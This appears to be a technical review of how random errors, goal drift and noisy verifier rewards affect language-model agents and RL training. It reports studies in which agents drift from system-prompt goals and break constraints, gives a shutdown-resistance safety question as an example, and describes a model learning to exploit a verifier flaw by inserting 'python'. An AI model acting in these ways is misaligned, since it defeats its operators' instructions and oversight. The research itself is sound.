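Consistency was low for all the models, and pass@k and pass^k were far apart. Overall reliability, which also covers things like coping with reworded instructions, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

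Deliberate sampling can't account for all of this variation. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to isolate other sources of variation such as rounding. On GAIA, the agents also used the live web, which can change between runs. The researchers warn that agents running at higher temperatures might be less consistent than those they tested. They used only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each, so other set-ups could give different results.

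The right measure depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for five solutions and keeps the best one benefits from variety, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without review needs every run to succeed, so pass^k is the better guide.

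## How random errors build up or cancel over a long task

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the risk per step falls to 0.1%, and the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. At that lower risk, its success rate falls to about 37% only when tasks are 1,000 steps long.

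These figures assume that every task carries the same risk. If half the tasks carry no risk and the other half carry 2% per step, the average is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step tasks. Many of its errors then fall on tasks that an earlier error has ruined.

### Correcting errors and amplifying them

Many errors don't ruin a task outright. They leave the agent slightly off course, and the next step starts from there. A simple model of this is

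x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + noise

where x(t) is how far off course the agent is after t steps, and the noise is a fresh random number at each step with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The number a sets how much of the existing deviation carries over. A delivery robot in a corridor might steer back towards the middle and remove a tenth of its deviation at each step (a = 0.9), or fail to notice the deviation and keep all of it (a = 1). With a = 1.1, every deviation grows by a tenth at each step, as the angle of a trailer grows when a driver reverses without correcting it.

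The part that carries over has a² times the old variance, and the new noise adds 1:

variance at step t + 1 = a² × (variance at step t) + 1

If the robot starts exactly on course, this gives the following figures. The typical deviation is the square root of the variance.

| a | Variance after 10 steps | Variance after 100 steps | Typical deviation after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
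| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 27 | about 900 million | about 30,000 |

Suppose each step multiplies a robot's deviation by a and adds independent random noise with variance 1. With a = 0.9, the variance of the deviation levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, where correction removes as much variance as the noise adds. With a = 1, the robot wanders at random, and the variance grows by 1 at every step. With a = 1.1, the earliest errors matter most, because a deviation of 1 at the first step grows to about 12,500 by step 100.

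How far the robot strays therefore depends on how it corrects its errors as well as on the amount of noise. When a = 1.1, halving the noise only delays the same deviation by about seven steps. With twice the original noise but a = 0.9, the robot's typical deviation levels off at 4.6.

The same model shows how systematic drift differs from random wandering. Suppose the robot's wheels also push it 0.2 to the left at every step. With a = 1, the drift and the typical wandering are both 5 after 25 steps. After 100 steps, the drift is 20 and the typical wandering is 10. A small consistent error therefore eventually overtakes a larger random one, unless the robot corrects itself, as it does with a = 0.9, where the drift never exceeds 2.

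A language model agent has no single value of a, but its earlier outputs affect its later ones because everything it writes, and every result a tool returns, goes into its context, the text the model reads before producing the next token. Suppose a customer support agent misreads an order number and copies it into its notes. If the lookup returns another customer's name, the agent may notice the mistake and go back, which is like having a below 1. But if the order looks plausible, the agent may approve a refund, write to the customer and close the case using the wrong number. Setting the temperature to zero after the first mistake wouldn't help, because the mistake is already in the context.

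### Measuring bias and variance in a model's errors

Researchers can run a model many times on the same task to see whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The work came from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic in the summer of 2025. It splits a model's error into two parts,

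error = bias² + variance

and defines error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions ÷ sum of error over all questions

The calculation is simplest for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Hägele and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task and recorded which unit tests its code passed. If a test fails in a share p of the runs, then

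error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p)

and the error-incoherence for that test is 1 − p. A test that fails in all 30 runs scores 0, one that fails in 15 scores 0.5, and one that fails in only 3 scores 0.9. A model can therefore become much more reliable while its error-incoherence rises, because the measure describes what kind of errors remain and not how many there are.

The researchers also used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. They took 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as the effect of random sampling. They asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so that a model could express uncertainty. Their main measure for these tests uses the Kullback–Leibler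 (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

error = KL(correct answer ‖ average prediction) + average of KL(average prediction ‖ single prediction)

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The average prediction here is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Squared differences between probabilities gave similar patterns.

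A fourth set of questions was about behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether the model would resist being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by the average number of tokens a model spent reasoning about them. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, for all the tasks and commercial models they measured. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. The researchers couldn't define a bias for safety questions without answer options, but the content of the answers also tended to vary more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, though the researchers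 picked this example for its unusually high variance.

More mistakes don't automatically mean higher error-incoherence. A unit test that fails in 15 of 30 runs has lower error-incoherence than one that fails in 3. Models reason for longer about harder questions, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, as a commenter suggested on LessWrong, a forum where people debated the paper. The commenter argued that harder questions simply produce more mistakes and hence more variance. Noise adding up over time doesn't automatically cause a rise either. For the robot with a = 1 and a constant push to the left, error-incoherence falls from 0.5 after 25 steps to 0.2 after 100, because the drift grows faster than the wandering.

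Difficulty can still produce the pattern in another way. Suppose a model always gets the same 95 out of 100 easy questions right and the other five wrong, perhaps because it has learned five false facts. Its error-incoherence on the easy questions is 0. If it gets each of 100 hard questions wrong half the time, its error-incoherence on those is about 0.5. The model would show the reported pattern even if longer reasoning had no effect on its consistency.

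To control for question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length, so that both halves contained the same questions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, while average accuracy was about the same in both halves. Splitting SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the higher incoherence of longer attempts.

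The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. On many questions, short arguments may lead to only one or two of the options, while long arguments can be found for all of them. The longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of how the questions are written. An early random token might also lead the model to try an unpromising approach, which would make the attempt both longer and more likely to end in an unusual answer.

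Making a model reason for longer would better test whether long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may give a model more opportunity to correct itself, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how the budgets work. They also cite Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced models to continue by inserting the word "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied. The effect of extra tokens therefore seems to depend on how the model uses them. There is good evidence that long reasoning and inconsistent errors are correlated, but the cause is still unclear.

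### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe that rise as noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more error-incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

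The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects that this is selective, because Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. A commenter replied that the researchers' own announcement had described the relationship as inconsistent. That description fits the data better than the abstract does. The data support the modest conclusion that making models larger doesn't reliably remove inconsistent errors.

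The paper also reports an older survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only 15 people took part, including the four who drew up the lists. RobertM adds that coherence in this sense seems unrelated to how much harm something can do to others.

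### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

In the multiple-choice tests, a model's aim and its ability to achieve it are hard to tell apart. Hägele and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which made the route to the bottom hard to follow. An ordinary optimisation program produced 20,000 example routes of 4,096 small steps each. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to write out the digits of the next step from the current position.

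During training, each transformer saw only positions from correct routes. In the test, it started each step from where its previous step had ended, so an early mistake could put it somewhere its training hadn't prepared it for. The researchers ran 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose along the way for all sizes, until the smaller transformers lost the route and stopped making progress, which limited their variance. Larger transformers had much less bias than smaller ones but only somewhat less variance. The paper concludes that as models grow, they learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

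This variance came from the different starting points, because the decoder always took the most likely token instead of sampling at random. The experiment is therefore evidence about how errors grow when a model's outputs become its next inputs, but not about the effect of adding noise.

RobertM argues that the experiment also provides little evidence about misaligned goals. The small transformers consistently missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the route, not because they were aiming elsewhere. A commenter defended the result as at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they get good at reaching it. But every example route led to the correct target, so the transformers had no wrong target to learn. The paper acknowledges a version of this limit, noting that the training objectives in its tasks were not meaningfully wrong and that bias might come to dominate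 as models improve if the objective is badly specified.

### Averaging several attempts

The standard way to reduce variance is to average several independent attempts. If each attempt has variance V, the average of E attempts has variance V/E, because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging does not reduce bias, because every attempt shares that error.

Hägele and colleagues tested this, which they call ensembling, with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten such groups of each size. Measured by squared differences, variance fell as 1/E and bias didn't change. For illustration, suppose a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3:

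| Attempts averaged (E) | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.09 |

Averaging has removed nearly three quarters of the error, and what remains is almost entirely consistent.

Averaging several attempts works for answers, but an agent can't average emails it has already sent. In a blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues say they expect ensembling to be impractical when actions are irreversible. An agent can still draw several proposals before it acts and take the action that most of them agree on. If each proposal is wrong 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong at about 0.03% of steps, and the agent completes 97% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. It has to generate three times as many proposals to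 do this. The method fails when the mistakes have a common cause. If the wrong order number is already in the support agent's notes, all three proposals will probably use it.

### Two meanings of "incoherent"

Most of the dispute over the paper was about the word "incoherence". In everyday English, an incoherent agent undermines its own efforts or has no stable aims. The first version of the paper used the word for the share of error due to variance, and RobertM says it switches between the two meanings. His example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence in the technical sense is almost 1, yet it makes hardly any errors, so the high score doesn't rule out that it could pursue a harmful goal effectively. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the same measure.

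Another commenter observed that the best strategy in many games is to mix moves at random. A rock-paper-scissors player who mixes perfectly would seem highly incoherent if a researcher counted only one move as correct. The paper avoids this problem by using tasks with one correct result, such as a passed test or the lowest point of a bowl, but its measure doesn't apply to tasks where variety is part of doing well.

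One of the researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The researcher suggested the more precise phrase "cross-sample error-consistency" and distinguished it from whether a model's errors within one transcript are related. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

High error-incoherence is some evidence against one fixed wrong goal shared by all runs, but not against goal-directed behaviour within a run. For example, an agent's first few random tokens might lead it to adopt one of ten wrong goals, which it then pursues consistently until the run ends. Its errors would vary a lot between runs, so its error-incoherence would be high. A commenter who defended the paper doubted that such an agent would be stable, because it would have to remember which goal it had picked or else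 switch erratically between several. A language model's context can serve as that memory, at least until the run ends.

The paper also argues from theory that consistent pursuit of a goal is hard to achieve. A language model is a dynamical system, whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and only a tiny share of such systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM answers with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that very few dynamical systems write grammatical English either. Training still finds those that do, because it searches for them. The paper's stronger theoretical argument is that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, as in the linear model with a = 1 or more. But companies are working hard to train agents that can correct themselves over long tasks, so a may fall as models improve.

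### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent can also depart from its goal in a consistent direction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) to instruct the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks made it impossible to do both. In each simulated quarter the agent received news and a budget, looked up emissions, and bought and sold stocks.

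In one setting, the agent received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. For example, a pension fund might complain that an environmental policy was costing its retirees money. The researchers ran each experiment with 20 seeds, which determined the messages an agent received, and compared each run with one without this pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal in the run without pressure, and 60% in the run with pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

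Every model drifted to some extent. After 30 quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agents had a plain instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were instructed to minimise emissions. Explicitly telling the agents to ignore the other goal reduced the drift significantly in all cases.

Arike and colleagues recorded any change towards the assigned goal as zero, so their scoring rule counts some random variation as drift. Suppose the pressure has no effect, but chance moves the agent's share of suitable investments up by 10 percentage points in half the runs and down by 10 in the others. The average score would be 0.05 instead of 0. That could matter for small scores, but it can't explain one of 0.93. An agent that buys the wrong stocks in nearly every run makes a consistent error, which Hägele's decomposition would count as bias.

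In another setting, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents kept behaving the same way after it ended. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though under the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold.

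Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, so the agents' distance from their instructions in the context probably doesn't explain most of it. The researchers then kept the original messages to the agent but replaced its past replies and actions with meaningless strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier turns. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copied the meaningless strings would also be unable to use its trading tools, so a high score in this test may reflect a loss of ability rather than a change of goal.

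### Drift that passes from one model to another

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, all the newer models resisted the pressure almost perfectly for 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

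The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its 30 quarters of messages and purchases in their context. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In terms of the linear model, these two behaved as if a were below 1, while Qwen3-235B behaved as if a were above 1. Qwen3-235B had looked perfectly stable when it started on course. Results for most models varied a lot between the ten seeds, so small differences in the context could decide whether an agent recovered.

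An agent's own past can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed the change and switched. The models were not trained between the two phases, so the failure to switch came from how they used their context.

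Some of the drift may come from an unclear prompt. The researchers repeated the takeover from GPT-4o mini with two system prompts, only one of which stated plainly that the agent should also reinvest money from existing holdings. With that prompt, GPT-5-mini's drift almost vanished, while most other models improved only slightly or not at all. But an unclear prompt can't explain every case. In a test where the agent had to switch goals partway through, the prompt told models to use their whole budget, yet several bought the right new stocks and kept the old ones, which Menon and colleagues count as drift.

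The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents were told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages pressed them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The task was simpler, which may have made recovery easier. The drift score measures obedience to the prompt rather than good conduct, since many people would prefer the agent that drifted here.

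*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) looked for drift in more realistic programming work, where agents had to add features while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others. According to the paper, the likely factors are how well the constraint fits the model's values, pressure from the surroundings, and accumulated context. Random sampling might determine when an agent first breaks a rule, but it doesn't explain why the agent would favour one side of a conflict.

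These results are compatible with the finding that errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent, because whether bias or variance dominates depends partly on what the agent encounters during the task. The science questions and programming tasks contained nothing that pushed a model steadily in one wrong direction. The fund simulation was designed to apply that kind of pressure, and did so far more persistently than an agent would normally experience.

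### Changing only the noise

None of these experiments varied only the amount of injected noise. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples and the random samples together in their main multiple-choice results. Menon and colleagues left the temperature at its default of 1, and their seeds also changed the available stocks and the messages. The temperature studies described earlier varied the noise, but they tested answers to separate questions rather than whether an agent keeps to a goal over a long task.

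A direct test would run the same agent many times at each of several temperatures, with the same stocks and messages. The average departure from the goal would measure drift, and the spread between runs would measure wandering. Both could rise with temperature. If an agent starts with all its money in the right stocks, a random mistake can only move money away from the goal. If the agent then copies its own mistakes, even unbiased noise could start a consistent drift.

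Researchers could also insert one wrong purchase in a chosen quarter, continue from there with and without sampling noise, and count how often the agent later sells the stock. This would come close to measuring *a* for a real agent. If most runs recovered at every temperature, extra noise would do little lasting harm. If few recovered, lowering the temperature would make the first mistake rarer, but the agent would still usually fail to recover from it.

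## Noise in the reward and whether it changes what a system values

An agent that copies its own mistakes can drift while they stay in its context, but a new run starts without them. Noise in the reward can have longer-lasting effects, because training uses rewards to change the agent's parameters. The effect depends on the stage at which the noise enters. It may appear only after the agent chooses, it may already be in the scores the agent compares, or it may affect the parameters through training.

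### Noise the agent cannot see when it chooses

Suppose the delivery robot's routes are worth 2, 1 and 0. After each trip, a fair coin toss either adds 3 to the recorded reward or subtracts 3. The corridor, the best route, then earns a recorded reward of 5 or −1, which still averages 2, and the other routes still average 1 and 0. Zero-mean noise leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged, so a robot that knows the averages chooses exactly as it would without the noise.

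This holds for an agent that maximises its average reward. If the robot instead maximised its chance of a reward above 2.5, and only the courtyard's reward had noise added, it would choose the courtyard, which gives 4 half the time, because the corridor always gives 2.

A robot that has to learn the averages needs more trips. After four trips on each route, its estimates are typically off by 1.5, so it may well rank the routes wrongly. After 100 trips, they are off by about 0.3. Until its estimates improve, the robot may take the wrong route, but its objective is still to maximise the same reward.

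### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose the robot's planner simulates 1,000 routes that are all worth 2, and each simulation has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2, so the highest score will average about 5.2, but the robot gets only 2 when it takes that route. With fewer routes the overestimate is smaller, averaging 1.5 for 10 routes and 2.5 for 100. The highest score is too high on average, even though the individual scores are unbiased, because the robot selects it partly for its error. Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

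In this example the robot gets less reward than the score predicted, but it loses nothing by its choice, since no route was better. It can lose reward when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the planner also knows a familiar route worth 4 and scores it exactly. At least one of the 1,000 untested routes will almost certainly score above 4 by luck, so the robot takes an untested route and gets 2.

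The planner can avoid this by giving less weight to noisy scores:

best estimate = average route + V/(V + N) × (score − average route)

Here V is the variance of the routes' true values and N is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a score 4 above the average suggests a true value 2 above it. A score without error needs no reduction. The planner can also simulate its chosen route again, because the new error did not affect the choice.

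If all the errors are the same size, the correction lowers the robot's expectations without changing its choice. With V and N both 1, the top-scoring route out of 1,000 is really about 2.3 better than average, while a planner without errors would find one 3.2 better than average.

Q-learning can store this mistake because its targets use the highest score among the next moves. If four next moves are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the four is about 1.03 too high on average. The update then passes this excess back to the previous move's score. Double Q-learning avoids the problem by keeping two sets of scores, picking the best next move with one and taking that move's score from the other.

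### How GRPO turns marks into parameters

In RLVR, the reward comes from a verifier, which can make mistakes. A checker whose answer key contains 1/2 may reject 0.5, and a short list of unit tests may accept a faulty program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On the MATH-500 test, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Researchers study these accidental errors by deliberately flipping marks.

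In GRPO, the usual training method, an answer's advantage measures how far its mark lies above or below its group's average, in standard deviations. After the verifier has marked a group of G answers, the training program changes the parameters by

(η/G) × sum of (advantage of the answer × gradient of the log of the answer's probability)

where η sets the step size and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely.

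Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random marking errors do to this process. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the chance that the verifier rewards a right answer, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the chance that it rewards a wrong one. The share of answers that earn a reward is

q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p

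and the standard deviation of the marks is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, right answers have an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ, and wrong answers have (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is

(TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

J is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin.

The next step is to find how this difference moves p. Consider the log-odds of a wrong answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). An answer with advantage A changes the log-odds by ηA(1 − p) if it is wrong and by −ηAp if it is right. Wrong answers occur with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change is −ηp(1 − p)J/σ. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

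average change in p per step = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, training has no average direction.

Suppose the model is right half the time, and the verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Then J is 0.7. The average advantage is 0.70 for right answers and −0.70 for wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, these advantages would be 1 and −1. Training therefore moves in the same direction, at about 70% of the speed.

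Rad and colleagues summarise this by saying that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. By their estimate, training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. The delay is much longer near the end of training if the verifier rejects some right answers. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation of the rewards falls as wrong answers become rarer, so each one produces a stronger correction. False rejections keep the standard deviation up and weaken that correction. Reducing the remaining errors to a hundredth then multiplies the number of steps needed by about 100, compared with about 10 for a perfect verifier.

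The final accuracy can also be lower. Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the original model, so accuracy stops improving where the reward and the penalty balance. With a lower J, they balance at a lower accuracy.

### A coding experiment with random marking errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight answers per group. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems.

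| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction matched the prediction in every row. The experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, because it stopped after two passes through the problems.

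False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J, as the formula predicts for a model that is usually wrong. When the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, only about 17% of the rewarded programs are right at the start, but when its only errors are rejections of right answers, every rewarded program is right. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is 0.7 in the first case, 1.6 in the second and 3.0 for a perfect verifier, and the gains were 1.8, 3.2 and 8.0 percentage points respectively.

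The formula fits the other rows less well. With J at 0.7, J/σ is about 1.5, but the model gained 5.8 points. With J at −0.1, the formula gives a loss of about half a point, but the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Treating all the problems as equally hard is crude, and something else probably added to the collapse. Rad and colleagues suggest answers may have grown longer until they hit the length limit. The training software gives such answers no reward, which would have lowered J further.

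### Correcting the reward

If designers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust its marks. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use

corrected reward = (mark − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the chance of rejecting a right answer. The denominator is J. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, a mark of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a mark of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These are the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

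The correction removes the bias but increases the variance, because the two possible rewards are now 1.43 apart instead of 1. If J were 0.1, they would be 10 apart, and one lucky mark could change the parameters a lot.

GRPO's normalisation also cancels the correction. If 4 answers out of 16 get a mark of 1, their advantage is 1.73 whether the rewards are the uncorrected 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected reward directly into the parameter update.

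The second method needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights each accepted answer by FNR and each rejected one by FNR − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training then directly penalizes only wrong answers, which is enough to make right ones more likely. Because this method doesn't divide by J, it works better under heavy noise.

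With artificial noise at these rates, both corrections brought Qwen and Llama models close to the results of training with perfect marks. The gains were smaller with the real errors of a rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. With the second correction, average scores on six mathematics tests rose by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models, compared with using the checker's marks unchanged. Simply rewarding the answers that passed the recheck did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models.

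In another test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. J was therefore positive for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With one correction the score reached 31.2%, and with the other 31.9%. Both corrections require leaving out GRPO's normalisation, and some of the gain may have come from that instead.

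### Which errors do the damage

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much less need for correction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems and inverted every test result for some groups of answers. With no results inverted, the average reward on 90 other problems was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that when they inverted up to 20% of groups, fell by about 2 points at 30%, and dropped sharply from 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, which is wider than the small differences measured up to 30%.

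Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability r, the average advantage is (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r times what it would be without noise, so most of the signal remains when r is small.

The same amount of noise did more harm when it was spread out. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, clean training reached a best score of 0.900. At a noise rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, inverting single answers gave 0.864, and inverting single test results gave 0.854. J is 0.8 in all three cases, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome, although some of these settings had only two runs.

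Normalisation can explain part of this. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. Without noise, their marks are equal, so every advantage is zero, and inverting every mark leaves the advantages at zero. If the noise flips only one mark, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and training pushes hard against it even though it is correct. With a 10% chance of a flip per answer, 57% of all-correct groups will contain at least one flipped mark.

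Errors with a pattern do even more harm than random ones. Replacing the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter language model as judge lowered the best score to 0.871, and a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it to 0.704. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on simple arithmetic tasks, in which including the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with error-free marks.

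When a trigger in the same experiment worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. This makes sense for easy tasks, because a model that can earn the reward on 85% of questions by answering correctly gains nothing from a trick that works on 50%. On questions the model usually gets wrong, the unreliable trick would still earn more reward. Randomness in a reward flaw therefore gives some protection against exploitation, but the least on the hardest tasks.

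### Random wandering of parameters

Noise can move a model's parameters even when it has no average direction. Consider a model that chooses between two options which the reward treats alike. Let x be the log-odds of the first option, starting at 0, so that each has a probability of 50%. Every training step raises or lowers x by 0.1 at random. After n steps, the typical displacement is

0.1 × √n

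which is 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 10,000. A log-odds of 10 is a probability of 99.995%. After 10,000 steps, about 77% of models will give one of the options a probability above 95%, although half of those will have settled on the first option and half on the second. A researcher who averaged the probabilities over many runs would find 50% and might conclude that nothing had happened.

Even a noisy reward can control the behaviour it measures if training lasts long enough, because a small consistent push eventually overtakes random wandering, as with the robot whose wheels pushed it to the left. Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure gets no such push unless it is connected to something the reward does measure.

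Rad and colleagues describe a similar effect in GRPO and compare it to genetic drift, in which a gene with no advantage spreads through a population by luck. The effect occurs even with a perfect verifier, because each group is a small sample of the answers the model could write. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so they are half as large in groups of 32 as in groups of 8. They also shrink as one option becomes nearly certain, because the model then rarely produces the other. The toy model's fluctuations don't shrink in this second way, so it exaggerates how far a real model would drift.

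### Rewards from coin flips

A verifier that tosses a fair coin has a J of zero, so training with it should change a model at random without improving it on average. The coding experiment fits this, with a change from about 12.8% to 13.4%. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports large improvements from random rewards in some models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Several other model families did not show similar gains.

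Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on each update, which Clip-Higher loosens. When random rewards happen to favour an unlikely token, the limit cuts the update short, but updates towards likely tokens go through in full. Random rewards then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

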